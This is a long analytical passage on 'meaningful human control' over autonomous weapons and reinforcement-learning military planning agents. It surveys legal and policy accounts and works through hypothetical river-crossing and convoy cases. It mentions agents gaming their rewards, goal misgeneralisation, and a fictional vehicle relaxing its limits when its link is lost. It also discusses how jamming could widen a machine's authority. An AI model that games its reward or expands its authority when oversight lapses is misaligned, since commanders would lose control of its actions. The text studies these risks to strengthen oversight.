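An inspector can check whether an operator had time, alternatives and freedom to refuse, but still needs a standard for how much of each is enough. "Meaningful human control" is the best-known name for such a standard. Campaigners and diplomats developed it for weapons that pick their own targets, so anyone using it for a planning agent has to work out which parts still apply.

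### From a campaign report to a diplomatic phrase

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013 with a report on UK policy towards autonomous weapons. British ministers had given assurances that weapons would stay under human control. Article 36 argued that these assurances meant little until the government explained what kind of control it had in mind, and called for meaningful human control over individual attacks.

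Governments that would not support a ban on autonomous weapons were often willing to discuss human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini give several reasons in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). People without technical knowledge understand the phrase "meaningful human control", and it is ambiguous enough for states with different positions to use. It also replaces the stubborn question of where automation ends and autonomy begins with a question about what people ought to do. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, endorsed the principle that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, agreement went no further because even supporters of the phrase differ on what makes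 control meaningful.

### Control over each attack

Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing for delegates to the CCW, start from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not control the weapon in any substantive sense. They then list what increases human control over a technology:

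- the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- the user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the setting;
- a person acts in time, and someone or something can intervene in time;
- identifiable people are accountable to a certain standard.

A deep RL policy meets the transparency requirement poorly. Roff and Moyes want operators to be able to question a system about its goals and subgoals, but a policy network contains no list of these that an operator could read. They also point out that predictability depends partly on the setting, so a weapon needs guidance and limits on where people may use it.

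They divide human control into three periods: before a war, through design, purchasing and training; during the war; and after it, through holding people to account. Their main concern is attacks, which they define as international humanitarian law does, as acts of violence against the enemy, and distinguish from operational and strategic planning. An agent that only drafts courses of action is therefore not their main concern, although the attacks in its plan are.

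Amoroso and Tamburrini keep the focus on choosing and attacking targets but reject a single level of control for every weapon. They reserve three roles for people, whatever the level. The "fail-safe actor" stops a malfunction from becoming an unlawful attack. The "accountability attractor" is in a position to answer for what happens. The "moral agency enactor" makes the decisions that affect human life, since in their view human dignity requires a moral agent to make them.

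Two of Amoroso and Tamburrini's examples show why the level of human control should vary. Israel's Harpy NG can circle an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars and attack one without further human action, and civilians may enter the area in that time. Germany's MANTIS, a defence against incoming munitions, also fires without further human action, but its intended targets are objects. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require the higher levels of control by default and allow exceptions only where states agree that less control is enough for a particular weapon and use.

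### Control through reasons and responsibility

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an account that does not depend on anybody watching a screen. They adapted it from a theory of moral responsibility, on which people are responsible for an action if it comes from their own capacity to respond to reasons. They set two conditions:

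- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** people can trace each outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

Suppose a commander wants a bridge left standing because an ambulance route crosses it. A planner that tracks this reason would avoid the bridge, but would stop avoiding it if the ambulances changed routes. If the planner avoids the bridge only because the ford scores better, it isn't tracking the reason, even if an operator approves every plan. Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation are both failures of tracking, and operator approval doesn't fix either.

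The tracking condition is hard to meet. A commander, an engineer and a government lawyer may have conflicting reasons, and somebody has to decide whose reasons count. The account also doesn't specify how reliably a system has to respond to them. It is well suited to planning agents because it covers their designers. In the TigerClaw experiments, the people who set the penalty for a lost unit had more influence over the plan than any officer who might have approved it later.

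### Control as part of command

Military writers often begin with the commander's duties. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires armed forces to be under a command responsible for the conduct of its subordinates, and requires commanders to prevent and suppress breaches of the law. On this view, control means that a commander can direct a force, find out what it is doing, stop violations and answer for the result. The commander does not need to watch each shot, just as a battalion commander does not watch each rifleman.

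Merel Ekelhof, a lawyer who has studied military targeting, argued in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that many people share control over an ordinary air strike. Intelligence staff identify the target, lawyers and planners assess it, a commander approves it, and the pilot who releases the weapon may know less about the target than any of them. An account of human control based only on the last person to act would therefore be wrong even for strikes without AI.

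If control is spread over a whole headquarters, everyone may assume somebody else has checked. The comparison with subordinates also has a weakness, because a soldier brings judgement to an order and has a duty to refuse one that is plainly unlawful. An RL agent has no such duty, so commanders who rely on one lose a check they normally have.

The U.S. standard comes from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control or a human in the loop. A person who assesses the area and decides to launch can meet the standard even if the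 weapon then operates autonomously.

### Where the accounts part

Under all these accounts, purely formal approval is not enough and someone should answer for the result, but an operator need not steer the system constantly.

| Account | What people have to control | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36; Roff and Moyes | Each attack, supported by good design and later accountability | Proposed legal duty |
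| Amoroso and Tamburrini | The choice and attack of targets, more strictly for some weapons than others | Proposed legal duty |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | The whole system, through the reasons it responds to | Moral condition and design aim |
| Responsible command | The force and the operation | Existing duty of commanders |
| U.S. directive | How, when, where and why to use a weapon | Department policy |

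The disagreement over whether humans must control each attack or the operation as a whole affects when a new human decision is needed. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If control is required for each attack, someone has to decide again before the drones pursue individual tanks. If it is required for the operation, the original order might cover the search, at least within the area the brigade chose. The U.S. definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, one that engages only targets or "specific target groups" chosen by an operator, leaves the case unclear.

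The consequences of lacking human control also depend on whether it is a legal duty or a design aim. Breaching a legal duty can make an attack unlawful and somebody liable. If control is a design aim, its absence gives a buyer reason to reject the product or an engineer reason to change the product, which can happen years before anyone is in danger. Control can be both, and an army could adopt the tracking condition for its software without waiting for a treaty.

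### Is the term too vague to apply?

Critics object that "meaningful human control" is too vague to guide anyone, because it fits both a person approving every shot and a person launching a weapon hours in advance. The phrase also gives engineers nothing specific to test in a planner. *Just Security* notes that neither it nor "appropriate levels of human judgment" has an agreed definition, and that people use such terms interchangeably although some concern technical capacity and others policy. Contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

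Supporters have a partial answer. Roff and Moyes use "meaningful" mainly to signal that negotiators still have to define the concept, and they expect the final line to be a political decision. In 2016, the U.S. mission to the United Nations defended the American wording as deliberately flexible because the right level of judgement changes with the environment. The law of armed conflict already uses open standards, requiring "feasible" precautions and forbidding "excessive" civilian harm without giving numbers for either.

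Those standards work, to the extent they do, because military lawyers apply them to particular attacks, and because manuals, investigations and courts have built up examples. Few such examples exist for control over AI systems. The level of control can reasonably vary between missions, but somebody has to set it before each mission begins. Otherwise, any level can look appropriate afterwards. Amoroso and Tamburrini's default would require whoever wants less control to justify it. But its exceptions need agreement between states, which have struggled to agree on much simpler points.

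### Duties that stay with people

International humanitarian law imposes duties that a planning agent cannot take over. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), they require parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. The U.S. Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* holds that the rules on attacks bind persons, not weapons.

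Additional Protocol I assigns the duty to take precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A staff officer who turns an agent's proposal into an order has planned the attack, even if the agent drafted it, and must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military. The Protocol also requires constant care for civilians in all military operations, including troop movements, so a convoy route through a crowded village can raise a legal question before anyone fires.

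Proportionality is the hardest duty to delegate to an RL agent. The person deciding must judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A reward function can include a number for each, but its designer chooses those numbers before the attack, without knowing what military value a particular bridge or hill will have at the time.

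The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might one day follow the law better than soldiers do, because they have no fear or anger and engineers could give them more cautious rules for firing. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that Arkin also saw "daunting problems", including telling targets apart. If machines do come to follow the law better, commanders might have a legal reason to use them as a precaution, but would still have the duty to choose, check and stop them.

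### Does planning software need a weapons review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether using a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons. A missile clearly needs a review, but lawyers disagree about whether a program that recommends targets for the missile also needs one.

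Software now combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when and what to strike, so CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole chain should count as a weapon system in its own right. Klaudia Klonowska, the international lawyer from the 2023 panel, has also argued that Article 36 reviews should extend to decision-support systems.

The practical counter-argument is that maps, weather forecasts and spreadsheets also influence attacks, and lawyers could not review them all as weapons. U.S. policy has recently moved towards faster and narrower reviews in at least one field, defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September memorandum that calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of lawyers receiving the necessary information. Systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, do not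 need extensive review.

A sensible test of whether software needs a review would be what it contributes to the decision. A program that displays river depths leaves the choice of target and means to the staff, but one that proposes which village to shell, with which weapons and when, has shaped the "method of warfare" even if an officer signs the order. The treaty does not settle this question, but the reasons for a review clearly apply to the second program.

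Reviewing an RL planner is also difficult because the same code can produce lawful or unlawful recommendations depending on the reward and the training scenarios. Directive 3000.09 addresses this for the weapons it covers by requiring new tests when machine learning changes how a system operates, but a planner can fall outside the directive because it is not a weapon. If each mission gets its own agent, as Corbett proposes for AGAMOTTO, lawyers could not review every policy in the few hours before it is used, so they would have to review the training procedure and the permitted range of missions instead.

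### The rules in late 2026

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that, contrary to news reports, the United States does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted an AI strategy to become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force". In June, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which reversed several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that the update is to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, and that commanders at every level remain personally accountable for the memorandum's obligations on AI.

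The deadline fell in early September, but no revised directive appears to be public, so the 2023 text remains the latest available. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep lethal force under human authority if enacted.

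Planning agents may fall outside the directive whatever the revision contains. *Just Security* gives the example of "agentic warfare", Scale AI's term for AI systems that plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. Such a system can propose courses of action to a commander, but the Pentagon's categories all concern a weapon selecting and engaging targets, so it is unclear where this fits.

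Doctrine may be changing faster than the directive. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of U.S. targeting doctrine. The revision describes a future move from systems in which a person initiates actions (a human in the loop) to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (a human on the loop). It also refers to serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for ethical guidelines, but does not provide those guidelines. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The doctrine and the official's statement can both be true, since the doctrine concerns the future and the official described present practice.

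The Pentagon also does not always follow its existing AI guidelines. In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the U.S. government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Department's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps staff apply the tenets had filled three of its ten posts. Some projects were at an early stage, and the tenets come from a memo that lacks the force of a departmental instruction. Ten projects are also too few to show how common the problem is.

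Britain's rules reach further into planning software because *JSP 936*, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, covers AI across defence and not only weapons. It implements five principles the Ministry adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, the British standard is "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as flexible as the American one.

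NATO's 2021 principles for military AI include governability, meaning among other things that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. NATO's research organisation has also studied meaningful human control as a problem of human-systems integration. This approach focuses on what screens, training and procedures have to provide rather than what the law should forbid, so it is more useful to somebody building a planner.

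Before the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN group of governmental experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not settle whether it would bind states. The conference met in Geneva for five days and ended early on 21 November. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the states gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, which 163 states had called for in a General Assembly committee.

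Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a measure. Even a strong protocol might not cover the agents that armies train to plan, because the talks concern weapons that select and engage targets after a person activates them. A planning agent that waits for an officer's decision neither selects nor engages targets.

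### Six conditions for an RL agent

No law or policy sets out how a headquarters should check its control over an RL planner. Accounts of meaningful human control differ in many ways, but they have enough in common to support a practical test. The six conditions below are drawn from those accounts and have no legal force.

| Condition | Main basis | Test before use |
|---|---|---|
| The operator knows the agent's limits | Accurate information, from Roff and Moyes | Predict whether the plan works in altered scenarios |
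| The operator can express the commander's intent | Tracking | Give two orders with different purposes and compare the plans |
| The operator has time | Timely human action | Find the latest moment at which a refusal still leaves another option |
| The operator has authority to refuse | The fail-safe role and responsible command | Have the operator refuse in an exercise where refusal is costly |
| The operator can change what the agent does | Timely intervention | Add a requirement and count how often the agent breaks it |
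| Investigators can link the operator and others to the outcome | Tracing and accountability | Reconstruct a past decision from the records |

The pass marks should rise with the harm a bad plan could do, and the commander should set them before seeing any plan. Meeting all six conditions would establish only that people controlled the decision, not that the attack was lawful, because a well-informed operator with plenty of time can still order a crime.

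### An armour-only river crossing

In a hypothetical case, a commander intends to hold the far bank of a river for twelve hours so that the division can cross. An agent trained in a simulator proposes that two tank companies cross at a ford at 05:00 while all the infantry stays behind. This resembles how the OpSim commander saved units by keeping the vulnerable ones away from the enemy.

The agent earns a reward for taking the far bank and loses 1 point for each friendly unit destroyed. Each simulated battle ends when the far bank is taken. The agent's estimates come from the simulator, and the last row shows the staff's own judgement.

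| | Armour alone | Armour and infantry |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly units lost | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Chance of taking the far bank | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of still holding it after twelve hours | 50% | 85% |

By the agent's score, armour alone is better by 1.1 points. Let w be the value of holding the bank, measured in lost units. The commander should prefer to send infantry when:

0.85w − 1.5 > 0.5w − 0.4, or w > 1.1/0.35, about 3.1

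A commander who would give up more than about three units to keep the crossing open should therefore reject the agent's plan. The division's whole attack depends on the crossing, so most commanders would probably reject it.

**Limits.** The operator needs to know that the simulated battles end once the bank is captured, and that the simulator contains no infantry with anti-tank missiles in the orchards beyond it. Reading a list of these limits doesn't prove that the operator understands them. A tester can prepare 20 variations of the scenario, including ten in which the plan fails, and ask the operator to predict whether the plan will succeed in each. Someone who guesses has only about a 2 per cent chance of getting 15 or more right. An operator who gets only 11 right does not yet know when to distrust the agent.

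**Intent.** This agent fails the condition because it takes only the coordinates of its objective, so the operator cannot tell it to hold the bank. Testing would expose the gap if experienced planners drew up different plans for "seize the bank and move on" and "seize the bank and hold it" while the agent produced the same plan for both. Even a careful operator cannot make the agent account for the twelve hours at the approval stage.

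**Time.** The proposal has to arrive early enough for the operator to refuse it and still have another plan ready. Checking it takes 40 minutes, drawing up another plan takes 90, and the tanks need 60 to reach the ford, so it has to arrive by 01:50. If it arrives at 02:30, the operator can still check it, but a refusal would leave the brigade with no plan ready for 05:00. A headquarters can avoid this by having the staff prepare an alternative while the agent is still training.

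**Authority to refuse.** The order for the night should name who may reject the agent's plan and state that nothing moves if that person does not answer. A major on the night shift may have this authority on paper but hesitate to use it if refusing means waking the brigade commander to defend the choice. An exercise in which refusing the plan delays the start would show whether the major uses the authority. The major should also be able to reject part of a plan, such as an artillery strike on a village near a ford, while accepting the use of the ford itself.

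Meaningful human control requires that the operator can change the agent's plan. For example, the operator may ask for one infantry company on the far bank by 06:00. If the agent accepts such requirements, testers can run it 50 times and count the violations, though even if they find none, the true violation rate could still be nearly 6 per cent. If the agent does not accept them, the staff can add the company by hand. The estimated loss of 0.4 units then no longer applies, because it was calculated for the plan without infantry. The staff have to simulate the edited plan or treat its losses as unknown.

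**Link to the outcome.** Suppose the brigade follows the original plan, missile teams destroy nine tanks, and the enemy retakes the bank by noon. The records should let an investigator recover the version of the agent, its reward, the scenario, the options on the screen and the name of the person who approved the plan. Names alone do not satisfy the tracing condition. Nobody was in a position to see the fault, because the designer knew that the simulated battles ended at capture but had never heard of this mission, while the major knew the mission but not how the simulated battles ended. Under Army doctrine the commander is still responsible. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, and the major could easily become one.

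The accounts differ on this crossing. Soldiers crew the tanks and decide when to fire, so the plan probably meets the U.S. standard. Article 36's demand would apply to the artillery strikes and to each tank engagement, and people could control all of those and still be carrying out a bad plan. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account identifies the actual fault, which is that the agent does not respond to the commander's reason for crossing.

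The staff could check before 05:00 whether that fault changes the answer by putting missile teams in the orchards, letting the simulated battles continue for twelve hours after the capture, and running both plans again. If armour alone still held the bank more often, the agent might have found something the staff had missed, and the major would have a reason besides its score to approve the plan.

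## Delegating authority when there is no time to approve each action

The staff planning the river crossing had several hours to rerun the simulation and argue about the result. A crew defending against a missile may have less than two minutes, and may fire too late if a person must approve every shot. The usual alternative is for the commander to delegate authority in advance, within set limits.

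### The case against approving every action

Missile defence is the clearest example. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has described a hypothetical case in which the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. According to SecurityWeek, he argued that a human operator might be unable to identify the target by eye, and that an automated response would carry little risk because it would take place in space against an attacking missile. He told Pirate Wires that software might also have to distinguish warheads from decoys and choose the weapon. By his account, even the AI company Anthropic, then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military AI, was open to automating missile defence.

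Suppose the sensors need 25 of the 90 seconds to track the missile and the interceptor needs 50 to reach it. That leaves 15 seconds for a person to decide. Someone who takes ten seconds over each decision could approve one interception, but not six at once. Cyber defence has the same problem. Breaking Defense (2019) listed attacks by botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, among the events that already moved too fast for human decision-makers.

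An RL agent can make too many decisions for a person to approve each one, even when none is urgent. Corbett's squad agent makes up to 5,000 decisions in a run. Approving them at ten seconds each would take nearly 14 hours.

Approval also requires a working communications link, which an enemy can cut. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes a June 2026 report that ten Ukrainian drones lost their link, then used onboard AI to identify and attack targets. The account comes from a Ukrainian drone developer. If it is accurate, a rule requiring approval for each attack would have prevented those drones from attacking once the link failed.

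The argument about opponents is harder to assess. In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) predicts that in wars after 2030, any military that keeps humans in or on the loop will lose. His prediction depends on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs every cognitive task at least as well as people. His evidence from current systems includes more than 13,000 U.S. strikes on Iran in 38 days, an average of one every 4.2 minutes, which he credits to Maven. Twenty teams sharing the work evenly would have about 84 minutes for each strike, so the figure shows that human approval would require enough staff, not that it would be impossible.

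An opponent with fewer checks also takes risks. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that deceptive inputs, corrupted data and electronic warfare can turn reliance on autonomy into a weakness. The strong Go program KataGo had such a weakness. In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the group concedes that a mandatory five-second delay could put U.S. weapons at a disadvantage. It also notes that the Aegis combat system works in seconds while supervisors can still override it.

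### Tasks measured in seconds and tasks measured in hours

The speed argument is strong for intercepting a missile and much weaker for planning an attack. The times below are illustrative.

| Task | Time available | When a person can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept a missile | Seconds | Before the attack, by setting limits; during it, by overriding |
| Isolate an infected computer | Less than a second to minutes | Beforehand, by listing machines that must stay connected |
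| Reposition escorts in an ambush | Seconds to minutes | Beforehand for small moves; at the time for large ones |
| Choose a course of action | Hours | At the time, after comparing alternatives |

Suppose a battalion takes three hours to draft a plan, ten minutes to check it and an hour to move. The check takes 4 per cent of the total time. If an agent drafts the plan in five minutes, the check takes 13 per cent, so the temptation to skip it grows as drafting gets faster. But the battalion still needs an hour to move, and an officer can check the plan during that hour.

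According to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, the real risks come more from generals who trust their dashboards too much than from killer drones, although weapons get most of the attention in this debate. If an army dropped human approval for planning because missile defence leaves no time for it, it would give up human judgement where there is time to use it.

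### What the commander fixes beforehand

Navies have delegated decisions to machines for decades. Phalanx and Goalkeeper, developed in the 1970s, defend ships against incoming threats at close range. Schraagen explains in *Bounded Autonomy* that operators switch these systems on and set limits, such as the minimum and maximum speed of a target. The system then attacks anything that meets those limits, while people supervise and can disable it. It will also destroy a friendly target that meets them, so the limits reduce the range of possible mistakes but don't prevent them all.

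A grant of authority to an RL agent must specify at least the purpose, the area, the duration, the permitted effects and the conditions for stopping. Software can check a position, the time or a list of allowed weapons. The purpose is harder to check, because the agent serves it only as far as its training and inputs allow.

How well an area limit protects civilians depends on which area people choose. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) cites a New York Times investigation which found that people directed the drone towards the station and AI then picked the specific target, believed to be propane tanks. Sending an armed drone to a petrol station would have endangered civilians even if the software had worked perfectly.

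Supporters of such limits do not think they hold back autonomy. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that commanders cannot field an autonomous system with confidence unless they can set bounds on it, and calls assurance a precondition for speed.

### Devitt's advance control directives

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes putting the limits in a formal document. People struggle to follow systems that act very fast or in large numbers, and also slow systems, such as an underwater vehicle on a long patrol where almost nothing happens. Devitt wants commanders to work through the decisions in simulation, where they would slow down a cyber-attack or speed up the patrol to a human pace and consult lawyers, engineers and experienced operators.

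The commander would then sign an advance control directive, which governs the system while nobody can communicate with it. Devitt suggests nine kinds of content:

- the system's capabilities and weaknesses;
- the terrain, weather and other conditions of use;
- the authorised missions and their parameters;
- legal obligations and other governance rules;
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk;
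- who is responsible for which functions;
- safety procedures;
- what to do with a damaged platform;
- the records needed for later review.

Devitt models this advance delegation on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. A patient who received misleading information has not really consented, and Devitt argues that a commander who saw only part of the relevant information similarly cannot bear full moral responsibility for what they signed.

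Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives are not linked to the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly and no conversation covers every turn it might take. She replies that people can restrict a machine to a subset of functions, and that it cannot change its mind about the agreement. The second point is weak for an RL agent, which can fail in a new situation without changing its mind, as the CoinRun agents did when they ran past the coin after it was moved.

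Rehearsal also applies only to the version of the agent that took part, so it does not suit Corbett's plan to train a new agent for each mission well. Her main example is Australia, which had not committed to the idea when she wrote.

### Meaningful human command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use Devitt's term for a looser arrangement. Devitt expects orders for machines to spell out many more options than orders for people do, whereas Hepworth and colleagues want the commander to state the intent and the limits and leave the method to the machine, which could pass parts of the task to other machines. They object to the word "control" because they take it to mean supervision with the ability to intervene, which needs a communications link that the enemy can jam.

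They illustrate the idea with a fictional uncrewed vehicle that has to take an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander picks a partly concealed route from three that the vehicle offers. The order puts concealment before speed and requires the vehicle to send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. When dust makes the vehicle easier to see, it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent and is within its authority. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message fails to get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves once the message arrives.

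The order did not specify what to do if nobody answered, and the vehicle relaxed a limit when that happened. Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working as it should, and most people would agree with what the vehicle did. Relaxing the limit is harmless when it concerns a few minutes of driving. If the same rule applied to a limit on firing, the enemy could widen a machine's authority by jamming its radio.

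### How far the analogy with mission command holds

According to *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (2024), command by intent developed when armies became too large for their means of communication. Reformers such as Moltke responded with training and procedures that let subordinates act without new orders. A commander who cannot reach a jammed drone has much the same problem, but the drone has not had the education that prepared officers to act on their own.

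| What a human subordinate brings | What an RL agent has | A partial substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Training shared with the commander | Simulated runs the commander may never have seen | Joint exercises with the exact version to be deployed |
| A common culture, including things no order needs to mention | Only what its inputs and reward cover | A written list of protected people and places |
| A legal duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders | No legal duties | A legal review beforehand and a named officer who answers for the grant |
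| The ability to question an order | Whatever reporting its designers added | Preset triggers that send the decision to a person |

The substitutes work only for situations that someone has anticipated. A lieutenant who sees a wedding party on the road can recognize that it should not be attacked, even if no list mentions weddings.

Hepworth and colleagues are more optimistic. In 2020 Robert Bunker assessed how far the principles of mission command apply to machines. He answered "no" for mutual trust and "yes and no" for shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues keep the "no" but change the other four to "yes", with qualifications for shared understanding and initiative. Their main support is the evacuation story they wrote, in which the vehicle correctly interprets a spoken order. They acknowledge that this capability is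 fictional and that researchers have not yet defined or measured a machine's understanding.

They also warn against seeing loyalty in a machine. In another of their examples, a supply vehicle stays close to the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its reward function, and soldiers could easily think it had grown attached. They might then expect the vehicle to protect the sergeant in a fight, which nothing in its training would lead it to do.

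### Synthesized Command and Control

In *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), an opinion article in Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the U.S. National Defense University propose building the commander's authority into the software. They argue that a commander who approves only the final strike steps in too late, while approving every earlier step would sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive. Their model, Synthesized Command and Control (SYNTHComm), would translate the commander's intent into constraints and weights that shape the system's behaviour throughout.

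The article describes an agent's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), where f is how quickly a part of that behaviour changes. Long-term objectives and rules belong at the low end, and reactions to local events at the high end. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part. Read as an ordinary filter, this gives the resulting behaviour:

S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

If the filter gives a vehicle's steady progress towards a depot a weight of 1 and its sudden reactions a weight of 0.3, the vehicle will hold its course more firmly. But the filter will weaken an emergency stop as much as an unjustified burst of fire, because both are sudden. Telling them apart requires information about the target and the law, which frequency does not provide. The article reports no experiment. It also uses S(f) for the resulting behaviour in the text but for supervisory constraints in a figure caption.

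A week earlier, *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) had outlined a more practical version, with mandatory human checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds, auditable decision logs, and levels of autonomy that vary with the risk and the time available. An army could test a checkpoint in an exercise, but it is unclear how an officer would choose or check W(f).

### A grant of authority for a convoy

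In a hypothetical case, an RL agent directs four uncrewed escort vehicles and six drones that protect twelve supply trucks. Soldiers drive the trucks, and a lieutenant rides in the first one. The 40 km drive to the depot should take about 80 minutes.

| Term | What the commander decides |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Get the crews and supplies to the depot, with the crews' lives ahead of the cargo |
| Area | The road and 1 km on either side, excluding a village at km 22 |
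| Duration | 14:00 to 16:00, or until the last truck arrives |
| Permitted without asking | Move escorts, lay smoke, jam hostile drones, and shoot down uncrewed aircraft within 500 m of the trucks |
| Only with a person's approval | Fire at people, vehicles or buildings; leave the area; split the convoy |
| Return to a person | A delay of more than ten minutes, a crewed aircraft nearby, sensors that disagree, two escorts lost, or six interceptors fired |
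| Stop firing at once | An order from the lieutenant, or a suspected hit on civilians or friendly forces |

If the agent reaches its limit of six interceptors, the attack may be larger than the commander planned for, or the agent may be shooting at birds. Either would be a reason for someone to review the situation.

At 14:30 a drone appears 1,500 m away and approaches at 25 metres per second. The agent will shoot it down without approval unless the lieutenant forbids the shot within 40 seconds, before the drone comes within 500 m. The agent then has 20 seconds to stop it. Ten minutes later a pickup truck turns out of a side road towards the convoy. The agent may move an escort into its path and lay smoke, but only the lieutenant can authorise fire. This delays the response if the driver is an attacker, but the commander accepted the delay because frightened civilians also drive towards convoys.

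If the link to headquarters fails, authority passes to the lieutenant over the convoy's local radio. If the radio also fails, the agent guides the escorts to the next covered halt on a list chosen beforehand. It may still shoot down drones until 16:00, after which it may only jam them and lay smoke. It treats every unanswered request as a refusal, so losing contact never gives it more authority. Separate software would have to enforce these terms, because training on convoy losses alone does not penalize an agent for violating the village boundary.

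### Why stopping can be the wrong default

Engineers often design machines to stop when something goes wrong, but stopping can also be dangerous. Schraagen describes self-driving cars that brake hard for pigeons and cause rear-end collisions. The evacuation vehicle would have endangered its patient by waiting at the fallen tree for a reply.

Suppose the convoy loses contact 20 minutes from its next covered halt. Its risk of being hit is 0.5 per cent for each minute on the move and 2 per cent for each minute standing on the open road. If it keeps going, the chance of at least one hit before it reaches cover is:

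1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10 per cent

If it waits 20 minutes for contact and then drives on, the chance is:

1 − (0.98²⁰ × 0.995²⁰), or about 40 per cent

An enemy that knows the convoy stops when it loses contact can jam the radio where it has set an ambush. But continuing is not always safer. If the last message warned of mines on the next bridge, the convoy should stop before reaching it.

"Stop" can also mean that the escorts stop moving, shooting or jamming, and each has different consequences during a drone attack. The commander therefore needs a fallback for each function, and sometimes for each stretch of road. When an attack on the enemy can wait, ceasing fire is usually the better default because little is lost except time.

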